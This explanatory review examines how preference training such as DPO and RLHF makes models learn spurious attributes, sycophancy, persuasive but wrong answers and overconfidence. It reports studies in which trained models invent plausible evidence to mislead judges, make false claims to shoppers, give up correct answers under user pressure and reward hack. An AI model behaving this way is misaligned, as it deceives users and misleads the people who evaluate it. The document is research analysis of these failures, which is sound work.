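DPO can pick up any attribute that helps to predict the chosen answer, not only length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe two ways this happens. They study a *log-linear* policy, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a normalising constant. For such a policy, DPO amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Its inputs are the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected answers.

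Take one feature that measures quality and one superficial attribute. Let $d_q$ be the quality of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $d_a$ be the same difference for the attribute. If all the implicit reward gaps are small, their general result reduces to a simple formula for how much the attribute adds to the implicit reward:

$$g_a = 2 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_a] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[d_q d_a]\,\mathbb{E}[d_q]}{\mathbb{E}[d_q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_a^2] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[d_q d_a]^2}.$$

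The attribute can matter because chosen answers have more of it on average, so $\mathbb{E}[d_a]$ is not zero. Moya and colleagues call this *mean spurious bias*. It can also matter because it varies with quality, so $\mathbb{E}[d_q d_a]$ is not zero, which they call *correlation leakage*. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same theory, describes an attribute in the second case as inheriting the predictive signal of quality.

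The first term in the numerator is the attribute's lead among chosen answers. The second subtracts the part of that lead already explained by the attribute's correlation with quality, so only the remainder gives the attribute weight.

In the earlier example, 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones contain an analogy, and judges care only about analogies. Suppose half of all answers are long. In half of the pairs, only the chosen answer contains an analogy, so $\mathbb{E}[d_q]$ is 0.5. Judges choose long answers more often than short ones, which makes $\mathbb{E}[d_a]$ 0.3. The other averages are $\mathbb{E}[d_q^2] = \mathbb{E}[d_a^2] = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[d_q d_a] = 0.3$. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0, so length gets no weight even though it predicts the winner and correlates with quality.

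Small changes to the example give length some weight:

| What changes | Implicit reward of length |
|---|---|
| Nothing: judges want analogies and the model detects them | 0 |
| Judges also lean slightly towards length, raising its average lead to 0.35 | 0.31 |
| The model mistakes whether an answer has an analogy 10% of the time | 0.56 |
| The model cannot detect analogies at all | 1.2 |

The last figure would be 1.39 without the approximation for small gaps. In the third row, length gets weight even with perfect judges and unlimited data, because it carries information about analogies that the model's faulty detection misses.

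### Does unlimited data remove the attribute?

Moya and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons the developer collects, an attribute "generically" receives some weight if chosen answers have more of it on average or if it correlates with quality. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, an article about the paper, says this holds even when the preference data perfectly match the real quality of answers.

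The word "generically" allows for exceptions in which the two terms cancel exactly. Such exceptions are infinitely rare among all possible values of the averages, but the averages in preference data are not arbitrary. If judges respond only to quality, and the attribute's average difference is proportional to the difference in quality, the terms cancel, as in the first row of the table. More generally, if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, quality is a weighted sum of features available to the model, and no attribute is a perfect copy of those features, then ordinary logistic regression recovers the right weights as the data grow, and the superficial attribute's weight goes to zero.

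With unlimited data, the attribute keeps its weight only if at least one of these conditions fails. Judges may favour the attribute themselves, the model's features may capture quality only imperfectly, or the relation between those features and quality may be too complicated for a weighted sum. All three are common in practice. A language model often cannot determine whether a factual claim is true, so a confident tone or a detailed answer may provide information about correctness that the model cannot get elsewhere.

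More data did not help in Moya and colleagues' experiment because the network had only noisy information about quality. They gave a small neural network features that depended on a hidden quality score. The features meant to represent quality contained a lot of noise, while one superficial feature followed the score almost exactly. The network relied on the superficial feature, which was statistically sound given the data. When the researchers reversed the correlation in the test pairs, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

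One of their simpler experiments is harder to reconcile with the argument about logistic regression. A log-linear model was given the true quality features, and the simulated judge used only those features, yet accuracy on reversed correlations levelled off just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. This may be because the researchers limited the total size of the weights, which tends to spread them over correlated features.

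In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta language model, to choose between descriptions of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The descriptions always included the relevant facts, so the model could in principle have ignored the irrelevant details, but with such a strong correlation the training pairs did very little to penalise using them. Correlations in real preference data are usually much weaker.

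A reader of the article objected that the usual worry is that judges choose answers that look good at a glance, in which case a model that learns to produce such answers has predicted their choices correctly. The theory of Moya and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the attribute does not affect the judges' choices. For most of the attributes in dispute, there is better evidence that judges favour them directly than that judges care only about quality.

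The same mathematics applies to fitting a reward model for RLHF, as Moya and colleagues note, because both methods use the same logistic loss on the same pairs. Supervised training on example answers has its own version of the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared supervised training with DPO and KTO, a related method that labels single answers as good or bad. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents, with artificial correlations affecting 10% or 90% of the data. Performance often, but not always, got worse as the correlations became more common.

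### Obvious attributes come first

An attribute that ends training with no weight can still gain some during training. Before the first update, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has the same influence. The first update therefore pushes each feature in proportion to how much more of it chosen answers have than rejected ones, on average. In the analogy example, length gets 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the push that analogies get, although the judges do not care about length. As training continues, the policy learns to rank pairs in which only one answer has an analogy, and those pairs lose influence. In the remaining pairs, length does not predict the choice, so they pull its weight back down.

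Moya and colleagues observed a similar path in one simulation where the attribute correlated with quality but did not affect the judge. Its weight rose well above its predicted final value, then drifted down, but was still above that value after 15,000 steps. Ending a DPO run early could leave much of this temporary preference in the model.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), by Im and Li, gives a more general reason to expect this order. It shows that DPO learns a behaviour faster when the chosen and rejected answers are easier to tell apart in the model's internal representation. When the data contain several behaviours, training tends to prioritise the most distinguishable ones. A heading or a numbered list is probably easier to distinguish than a subtle mistake in an argument. If so, the model will learn formatting more thoroughly than correctness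 in a short run, even if judges value correctness more. But Im and Li's result concerns the speed of learning, so a longer run may partly correct the imbalance.

### One model for the good answers and another for the bad

Some developers use a large model to write every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family to write every rejected one, so no answers need to be judged. This method is based on the *delta learning hypothesis*, the hypothesis that the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. Nearly half of the DPO data for Olmo 3 came from one such pair, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

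With data like this, the best predictor of the label is who wrote the answer. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the chosen answers writes $y$, and let $p_R(y)$ be the same for the model behind the rejected ones. Given two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ in unknown order, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}.$$

The logarithm is a difference between two scores, so the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the score of an answer equal to $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Quality affects this score only if it makes one author more likely than the other to have written the answer, and an author's favourite phrase affects it in the same way.

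Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single attribute predicts the label. Let it appear in a share $p_1$ of the chosen model's answers and a share $p_2$ of the rejected model's, with $p_1$ the larger. Guessing that the answer with the attribute was chosen is right when only the chosen answer has it. When both or neither have it, the guess is right half the time. The accuracy is

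$$p_1(1-p_2) + \tfrac12\big[p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

If the large model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, headings alone predict 75% of the labels. Adding more pairs does not change this, because the same two models write all of them.

The figure of 75% includes pairs in which both answers or neither has a heading, and these give no information about the attribute. When exactly one answer has a heading, that answer is chosen 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.23. If nothing else distinguished the two models, ideal DPO with β at 1 would multiply the odds of a heading by 9.3. A policy that used headings in 30% of its answers would end at 80%, the same rate as the large model. A policy that started at 80% would end at 97%, above both models that wrote the data. With a smaller β, either policy would use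 headings in almost every answer.

An attribute can also fail to predict labels across the whole dataset and still predict them well within each part of it. Suppose the large model uses headings 50 percentage points more often than the small one in mathematics and 50 points less often in programming. With equal numbers of prompts in each subject, headings predict labels at chance overall but with 75% accuracy within each subject. Because the policy can distinguish the subjects from the prompts, it can learn to use headings differently in each.

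### What happened when researchers tried single pairs

To test whether this matters, Curci and colleagues used the preference data for a small model, OLMo2-1B. Many models had written the original answers, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the same prompts but had pairs of models rewrite the answers. DPO on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. DPO on data from a single pair changed the score by an average of −0.14 points across five pairs, with a range of −0.88 to +0.67.

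The original data had a judge as well as more authors, so the comparison changes two things at once. Curci and colleagues therefore also built a dataset with nine authors and no judge. They sorted the authors into three tiers by benchmark results, and the chosen answer in each pair was the one from the higher tier. The next table shows the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points, for four other models.

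| Trained model | Many authors and a judge | One pair of authors | Nine authors, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more authors improved three of the four models but closed only between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the judged data. The judge probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, because a judge can recognise when a small model writes the better answer. Most of the improvement from extra authors was on an instruction-following test, and some other scores fell.

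Length explains part of the result for some pairs. The chosen answer was longer in 55% of cases in the original data, compared with about 82% for the Qwen pairs and 87% for the Gemma pair. But the two OLMo2 pairs also did badly, and their chosen answers were longer in only 48% and 44% of cases. All the training used a length-normalised loss.

Curci and colleagues next looked for traces of style in answers to school mathematics questions. They gave a simple classifier only eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the way the final answer was marked. For one OLMo2 pair, it scored a randomly drawn chosen answer higher than a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, selected as an extreme case, it did so every time. This shows that the policy could have learned to rely on formatting, but not that it did. They acknowledge that they did not test this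 directly by changing the formatting features and training again.

The method can also work. The developers of Olmo 3 found that single-pair data and judged data complemented each other. Curci and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and single-pair data needed much lower learning rates to avoid serious damage, so the apparent size of the disadvantage may depend on the choice of settings.

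### A habit that appears in none of the data

In the single-pair part of the Olmo 3 data, no judge compared the answers, so the first premise does not apply. Yet the policy still acquired a habit that many people consider harmful, giving up correct answers when the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured this habit using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly. Each answer was followed by one of eleven objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Later training on checkable tasks left the rate about the same.

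The preference data contained almost nothing that could have directly taught the model to abandon correct answers under pressure. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. A search of about 260,000 examples found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method linked to sycophancy had little effect.

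However, of the two models that wrote the single-pair data, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two models, the policy gave in 35% of the time. When they kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Across 15 pairs of authors from three model families, the logarithm of the ratio between the authors' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policy's rate. This roughly fits the formula above, in which the policy learns from the ratio of the authors' probabilities. The fit is only rough because the formula concerns the probability of answers in the data, while the test measures behaviour in conversations outside the data. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect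 a difference in size or ability. The policy could be learning to resemble the more capable author in general, including its sycophancy.

Comparing answers seems to be important for the effect. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Blank and colleagues also tried six other losses that use both chosen and rejected answers, and all of them raised the rate at least as much as DPO. One of these, IPO, aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, so it does not keep widening the gap without limit. The transfer therefore does not depend on the unlimited widening that one-sided labels can cause, though that widening can make it worse.

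The part of the Olmo 3 data that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from 23 models, caused less than half of the increase. Tülu 3's official DPO data also came from a pool of models with a judge, and the model's rate of giving in fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Whether DPO raises sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the answers.

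### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In DPO, the policy can over-optimise against the implicit reward, much as it can against a separate reward model. Curci and colleagues measured the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. Accuracy was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data, and the margins were larger, but the benchmark results were worse. They call this reward hacking. The policy had become better at distinguishing which model wrote an answer, and a developer watching only the training statistics would have thought the run was going unusually well.

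The high accuracy is suspicious because benchmark scores did not improve. High accuracy alone does not prove that a policy is exploiting a shortcut, since labels that depend on the author are also easier to predict than a judge's labels, which may be inconsistent or depend on details that the policy cannot detect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, measured over-optimisation more directly. They trained policies with DPO and related losses at different strengths. As with separate reward models, quality first improved and then declined as the policy moved further from the reference policy. The decline often began during the first pass through the preference data. This fits the argument about fixed data, since a policy far from its starting point writes answers unlike those in any of the pairs.

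As with RLHF, this decline and amplification can each occur without the other. The single-pair results suggest a case where they occur together, but the evidence for the link is indirect.

### How much of the learned preference is style?

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of a model's internal features preference training uses, whereas benchmark scores and counts of lists measure only what the policy does after training. They used two models, of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which have a readable meaning. They trained a small add-on that turns these components up or down for each prompt, rather than changing the whole model. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference policy.

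The researchers then removed groups of components from the add-on's control and measured how much the training loss rose. A larger rise means that training had relied more on that group. In the smaller model, removing components related to style and formatting raised the loss about 37 times as much, per component, as removing those related to honesty and safety. In the larger model, the ratio was about 6. The add-on had apparently learned to fit the preference data mainly by adjusting style and formatting.

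The two models' ratios differ sixfold, so neither should be taken as typical. The grouping of components also depends on short, automatically written descriptions, which are often incomplete or wrong. For example, a component labelled "numbered lists" may also help the model reason in steps. Even with perfect labels, we would expect style to count for more in an average over all prompts, because every answer has a style, while honesty and safety matter to only some prompts.

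The training was also far from ideal, because scores on mathematics collapsed, so a carefully tuned run might not rely on style to the same extent. SimPO has no reference policy to keep the model close to its starting point, so the result may not carry over to DPO. The experiment measured the loss on preference data, which can show that style helped to predict the chosen answers but not whether the judges were wrong to prefer them.

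## Whether training makes models more convincing without making them more correct

The fourth premise is that training a model towards other qualities that judges reward makes its answers less correct. Most experiments have tested a weaker claim, that training makes answers more convincing without changing their accuracy. This would also be harmful, because people would accept more of the wrong answers.

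An answer is right if it is true or does what the task requires, and it looks right if a judge accepts it in the time available. A program that passes the three tests a reviewer tries but crashes on long inputs looks right but is wrong. Misleading someone, in the stronger sense, also involves a conflict between what a model writes and what it treats as probable. For example, a shopping assistant might tell a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but assign that claim a low probability when asked in a multiple-choice question. Training can produce wrong answers that look right even without this conflict, because the reward only has to favour features that make errors hard to notice.

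### Judges with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with correctness before and after training. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and became the standard citation for the claim in its title.

For the reading comprehension task, the language model (based on Llama-2-7B) had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The other task was to write a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 on average.

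The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate a human reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest benchmark tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

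People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
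|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The often-quoted increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in wrong answers accepted come from the first and last rows and are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers about 60% more often. An error rate of 58.5% is also worse than random guessing.

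The acceptance rates come from roughly 100 questions per comparison that both models got wrong, so a rise of 24 points has a margin of error of about 13 points. The judges seemed to be making an effort, since on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

The judges' comments suggest why they went wrong. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more plausible. The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of its wrong programs passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem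 passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let the judge find the error.

Wen and colleagues called this behaviour unintended, because nobody had prompted or trained the models to deceive. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The models may have represented nothing like deception, or the detector may have missed it.

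### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had wanted to build on this work, inspected its code and found that the reward models never received the passage. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025. Each reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so its score could reflect whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether the passage supported it. The original paper also leaves the passage out of its list of training inputs, but does not discuss the omission.

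The model in training had a similar handicap, because the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for 86 to 89% of them. When they reran the training, each model ended up choosing a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter gets about half of two-choice questions right, which would explain why correctness stayed flat.

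They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Reward rose during training along with accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is a serious objection to the reading results, and a careful developer would have treated both omissions as bugs. However, the new experiment covers only the general reward model and changes several things at once. It used a newer model and added reasoning, and its prompts included an instruction to distrust any quotation not marked as an exact match with the passage, which makes invented evidence much easier to catch.

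A further run kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that access to the passage mattered a great deal. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and that no longer happened. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. This run cannot rule that out, because no human judges saw its answers, and nobody ran a new human study of the repaired version either.

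In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long text. This defence has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour and the judges had three minutes. Even before training, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The critics point out that judges without the passage in the earlier research that inspired this design had other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing the other side.

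The reply is less convincing about the shortened passages given to the model in training. The researchers correctly note that popular training software often cuts long inputs, but the judges' limited time doesn't justify withholding part of the passage from the model. A model that cannot find the right answer can do little to improve its reward except argue more persuasively, however good the judge is. However, when Wen and colleagues trained the models to maximise true correctness, accuracy rose on both tasks. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model trained on the reading task could still learn something from them.

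The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward was based on a pair of easy tests, so the result provides little evidence about learned preferences in particular. It suggests that any incomplete check, including a program used for verifiable rewards, can teach a model to pass the check while failing the task.

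### Why it matters whether judges can check

Both sides accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they disagree about how often ordinary training does so. The formula for the best policy helps to separate the cases. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and argues persuasively in 20% of both its right and its wrong answers. Judges prefer a persuasive answer to a plain one 70% of the time, and the KL coefficient β is 0.2. The outcome depends on whether the judges also notice which answer is right.

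| | Right answers | Persuasive answers | Both wrong and persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| After training, judges cannot check | 50% | 95% | 47% |
| After training, judges prefer the right answer 60% of the time | 88% | 95% | 11% |

Even a weak ability to check answers makes a large difference, because optimisation multiplies the preference for right answers as well as persuasive ones. Readers meet far fewer wrong answers as a result, but the remaining ones are still more convincing than before, since 95% of wrong answers are now persuasive in both cases.

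The example assumes that the model can find the right answer and that being right does not conflict with being persuasive. In the original reading experiment, the reward model could not check answers, and the model being trained usually could not find the right one. Accuracy rose in the repaired version, where the reward model could check answers and the model being trained could find the right one.

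Sometimes the two goals conflict because the false answer is itself the attractive one, which is the full form of the fourth premise. For example, a customer who wants an 8K television would rather hear that the cheapest model has 8K. If judges prefer the false answer 60% of the time, then by the same calculation, the share of right answers falls from 50% to 12%.

### Customers who cannot see the product

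The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, come close to this case. The assistant received a table of product features, while customers saw only the prices and had to ask about the rest. Customers who rated the conversation right away could not tell whether the assistant's claims were true.

For the delayed ratings, the researchers generated the outcome of each purchase separately from what the assistant said. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution can raise a customer's expectations, but it cannot change the television's resolution, so it does not improve the assistant's delayed ratings.

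In the human study, 200 participants used an assistant trained with DPO on either immediate or delayed ratings. The outcome score, defined earlier, runs from −1 to 1. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to keep or return their purchases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
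| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only ratings made right after the conversation would have seen no difference between them. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, participants' satisfaction right after the conversation did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

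The study did not test the assistant from before preference training, so it cannot show that training made things worse for these people. The evidence for a decline comes from simulated customers. The environment is also unusually hard, since real shoppers can often read a product page or a review.

In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by largely the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the false claims themselves. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to whether they are true. They reused the assistants trained on immediate ratings and varied what the feature table showed for the cheapest product. The table below gives the share of conversations in which an assistant based on Llama-3-8B claimed that this product had the feature the customer wanted.

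| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a false or unsupported claim by about 16 when the product lacked the feature and by about 21 when the assistant had no information. With equal numbers of each case, the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44% because customers rewarded good news.

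The assistant could have become confused about the products, or it could have stopped reporting what its information showed. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant about each fact in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave each option. These probabilities changed much less than the claims did. The researchers' "Bullshit Index", which is one minus the absolute correlation between the probabilities and the claims, rose by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a model mislead in the stronger sense. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can differ from its conversation for other reasons, so they are an imperfect guide to what it "believes".

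They also counted forms of misleading language, including paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. For example, an investment adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Paltering was associated with customer outcome scores that were 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards.

The four forms of misleading language became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in shopping conversations, but only 8 to 10 points more common in a varied set of 2,400 scenarios with other assistants, and 4 to 10 points on political questions. A language model assigned these labels, and human raters hardly agreed on them, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison of claims with the feature table is more reliable because the right answer is known. On a general test of made-up facts, Liang and colleagues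 found that training on immediate ratings lowered the assistant's score only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.43, while training on delayed ratings raised it to 0.50.

### Stated confidence

A model can also convince people by sounding sure. Hosking and colleagues found that judges miss more errors in assertive text, so one would expect preference training to make models overconfident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a question and then state their confidence from 0 to 10. On a test of common-sense questions, models trained with PPO or DPO chose the top of the scale more often than they had before preference training.

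To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers made two copies of each answer, added a line with a confidence between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other, and scored both. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether judges had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO showed the same pattern.

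Overconfidence is harmful if it makes confidence a poor guide to accuracy. The usual measure is *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20 points. The next table gives this error for Llama3-8B answering without written reasoning. None of the training prompts in ordinary PPO asked for a confidence score, but some did for the models in the last two columns.

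| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | The same, with a corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Science exam questions | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Popular misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

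Leng and colleagues summarise their results as a decline in calibration after ordinary PPO, but for this model calibration error fell on four of the six tests without written reasoning and on five with it. For their other model, Mistral-7B, the error without reasoning rose on five of the six tests, though never by more than two points.

The third column of figures is better evidence for the mechanism. When training included answers with a stated confidence, the reward model could reward high confidence directly. Calibration error then rose on five of the six tests compared with ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed within about three points. The researchers then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that judges had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. This change alone reduced the error on every test. The reward model's bias towards confidence was therefore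 a cause of the miscalibration, at least when training asked for confidence scores.

### Near-certain errors

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Users do not see these probabilities, so high ones do not persuade them, but software can use them to flag doubtful answers for review. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that these probabilities are generally well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after later training stages.

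Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 factual questions to compare five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished versions of the same models. The finished models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95% as the base models did.

The multiples exaggerate how unreliable confident answers have become, because finished models also gave many more right answers with near certainty. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from 3 or 4% to between 11 and 26%. That is still a large increase, since a well-calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of them.

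It is less clear how much of this comes from preference training, because the finished models had also gone through instruction tuning and used a chat format that the base models did not. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves, because near-certain errors remained more common without the chat format, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. For Llama-3-8B, these errors rose from 18 to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it, so changes in the model's weights alone account for about 15% of the increase. They account for about a third of it for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B.

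A separate experiment isolates the effect of DPO. A Mistral-7B model gave 1,615 near-certain wrong answers before DPO and 1,630 after one pass through the preference data. After eight passes, far more than usual, it gave 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. The increase in wrong answers fits the earlier point that widening the gap between the two answers can always lower the DPO loss further. With a ceiling on that gap, the model gave 1,559 near-certain wrong answers after eight passes and kept its accuracy. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth even without a ceiling.

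Overconfidence of this kind can arise without biased judges. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on the same data with supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO. In each DPO pair, the chosen answer was the training label and the rejected one was a random wrong option or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string, so no judge's preference for confidence could have affected the pairs. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Some of the overconfidence blamed on human preferences may therefore come from the training objective.

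### When preference training improves accuracy

Preference training often makes models more accurate. In Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons, six with written reasoning and six without, ordinary PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B in ten. The largest gain was on school mathematics with written reasoning, from 54.8% to 73.9%.

Calibration error on that test fell by 18 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. Accuracy and calibration error add up to about 99% both before and after training, which suggests that the model's average stated confidence stayed at about that level. The model was no better at detecting its own mistakes, but a user who took its confidence at face value would have been misled less often because more of its answers were correct.

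Without written reasoning, accuracy on the same mathematics questions fell slightly, from 12.2% to 11.0%. PPO therefore seems to have improved the model's written reasoning rather than its ability to answer immediately. Such gains are not guaranteed. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, iterative DPO raised accuracy on school mathematics, but PPO lowered it.

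## Agreement with the user and training on user ratings

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more closely than any other attribute. It is harder to classify than length or formatting because its value depends on who is asking and whether they are right. A chatbot should usually agree with an engineer who points out that it has misread a table, but the same reply would be sycophantic if a customer made the same complaint and was wrong.

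A reply can reject what a user claims and still flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." They call this *social sycophancy*, meaning that a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with what they literally said.

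A model is sycophantic if it correctly names the capital of Australia until a user suggests Sydney. If it answers Sydney to everyone, it lacks the knowledge. Many tests therefore compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion, and Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model would make without a hint from the user.

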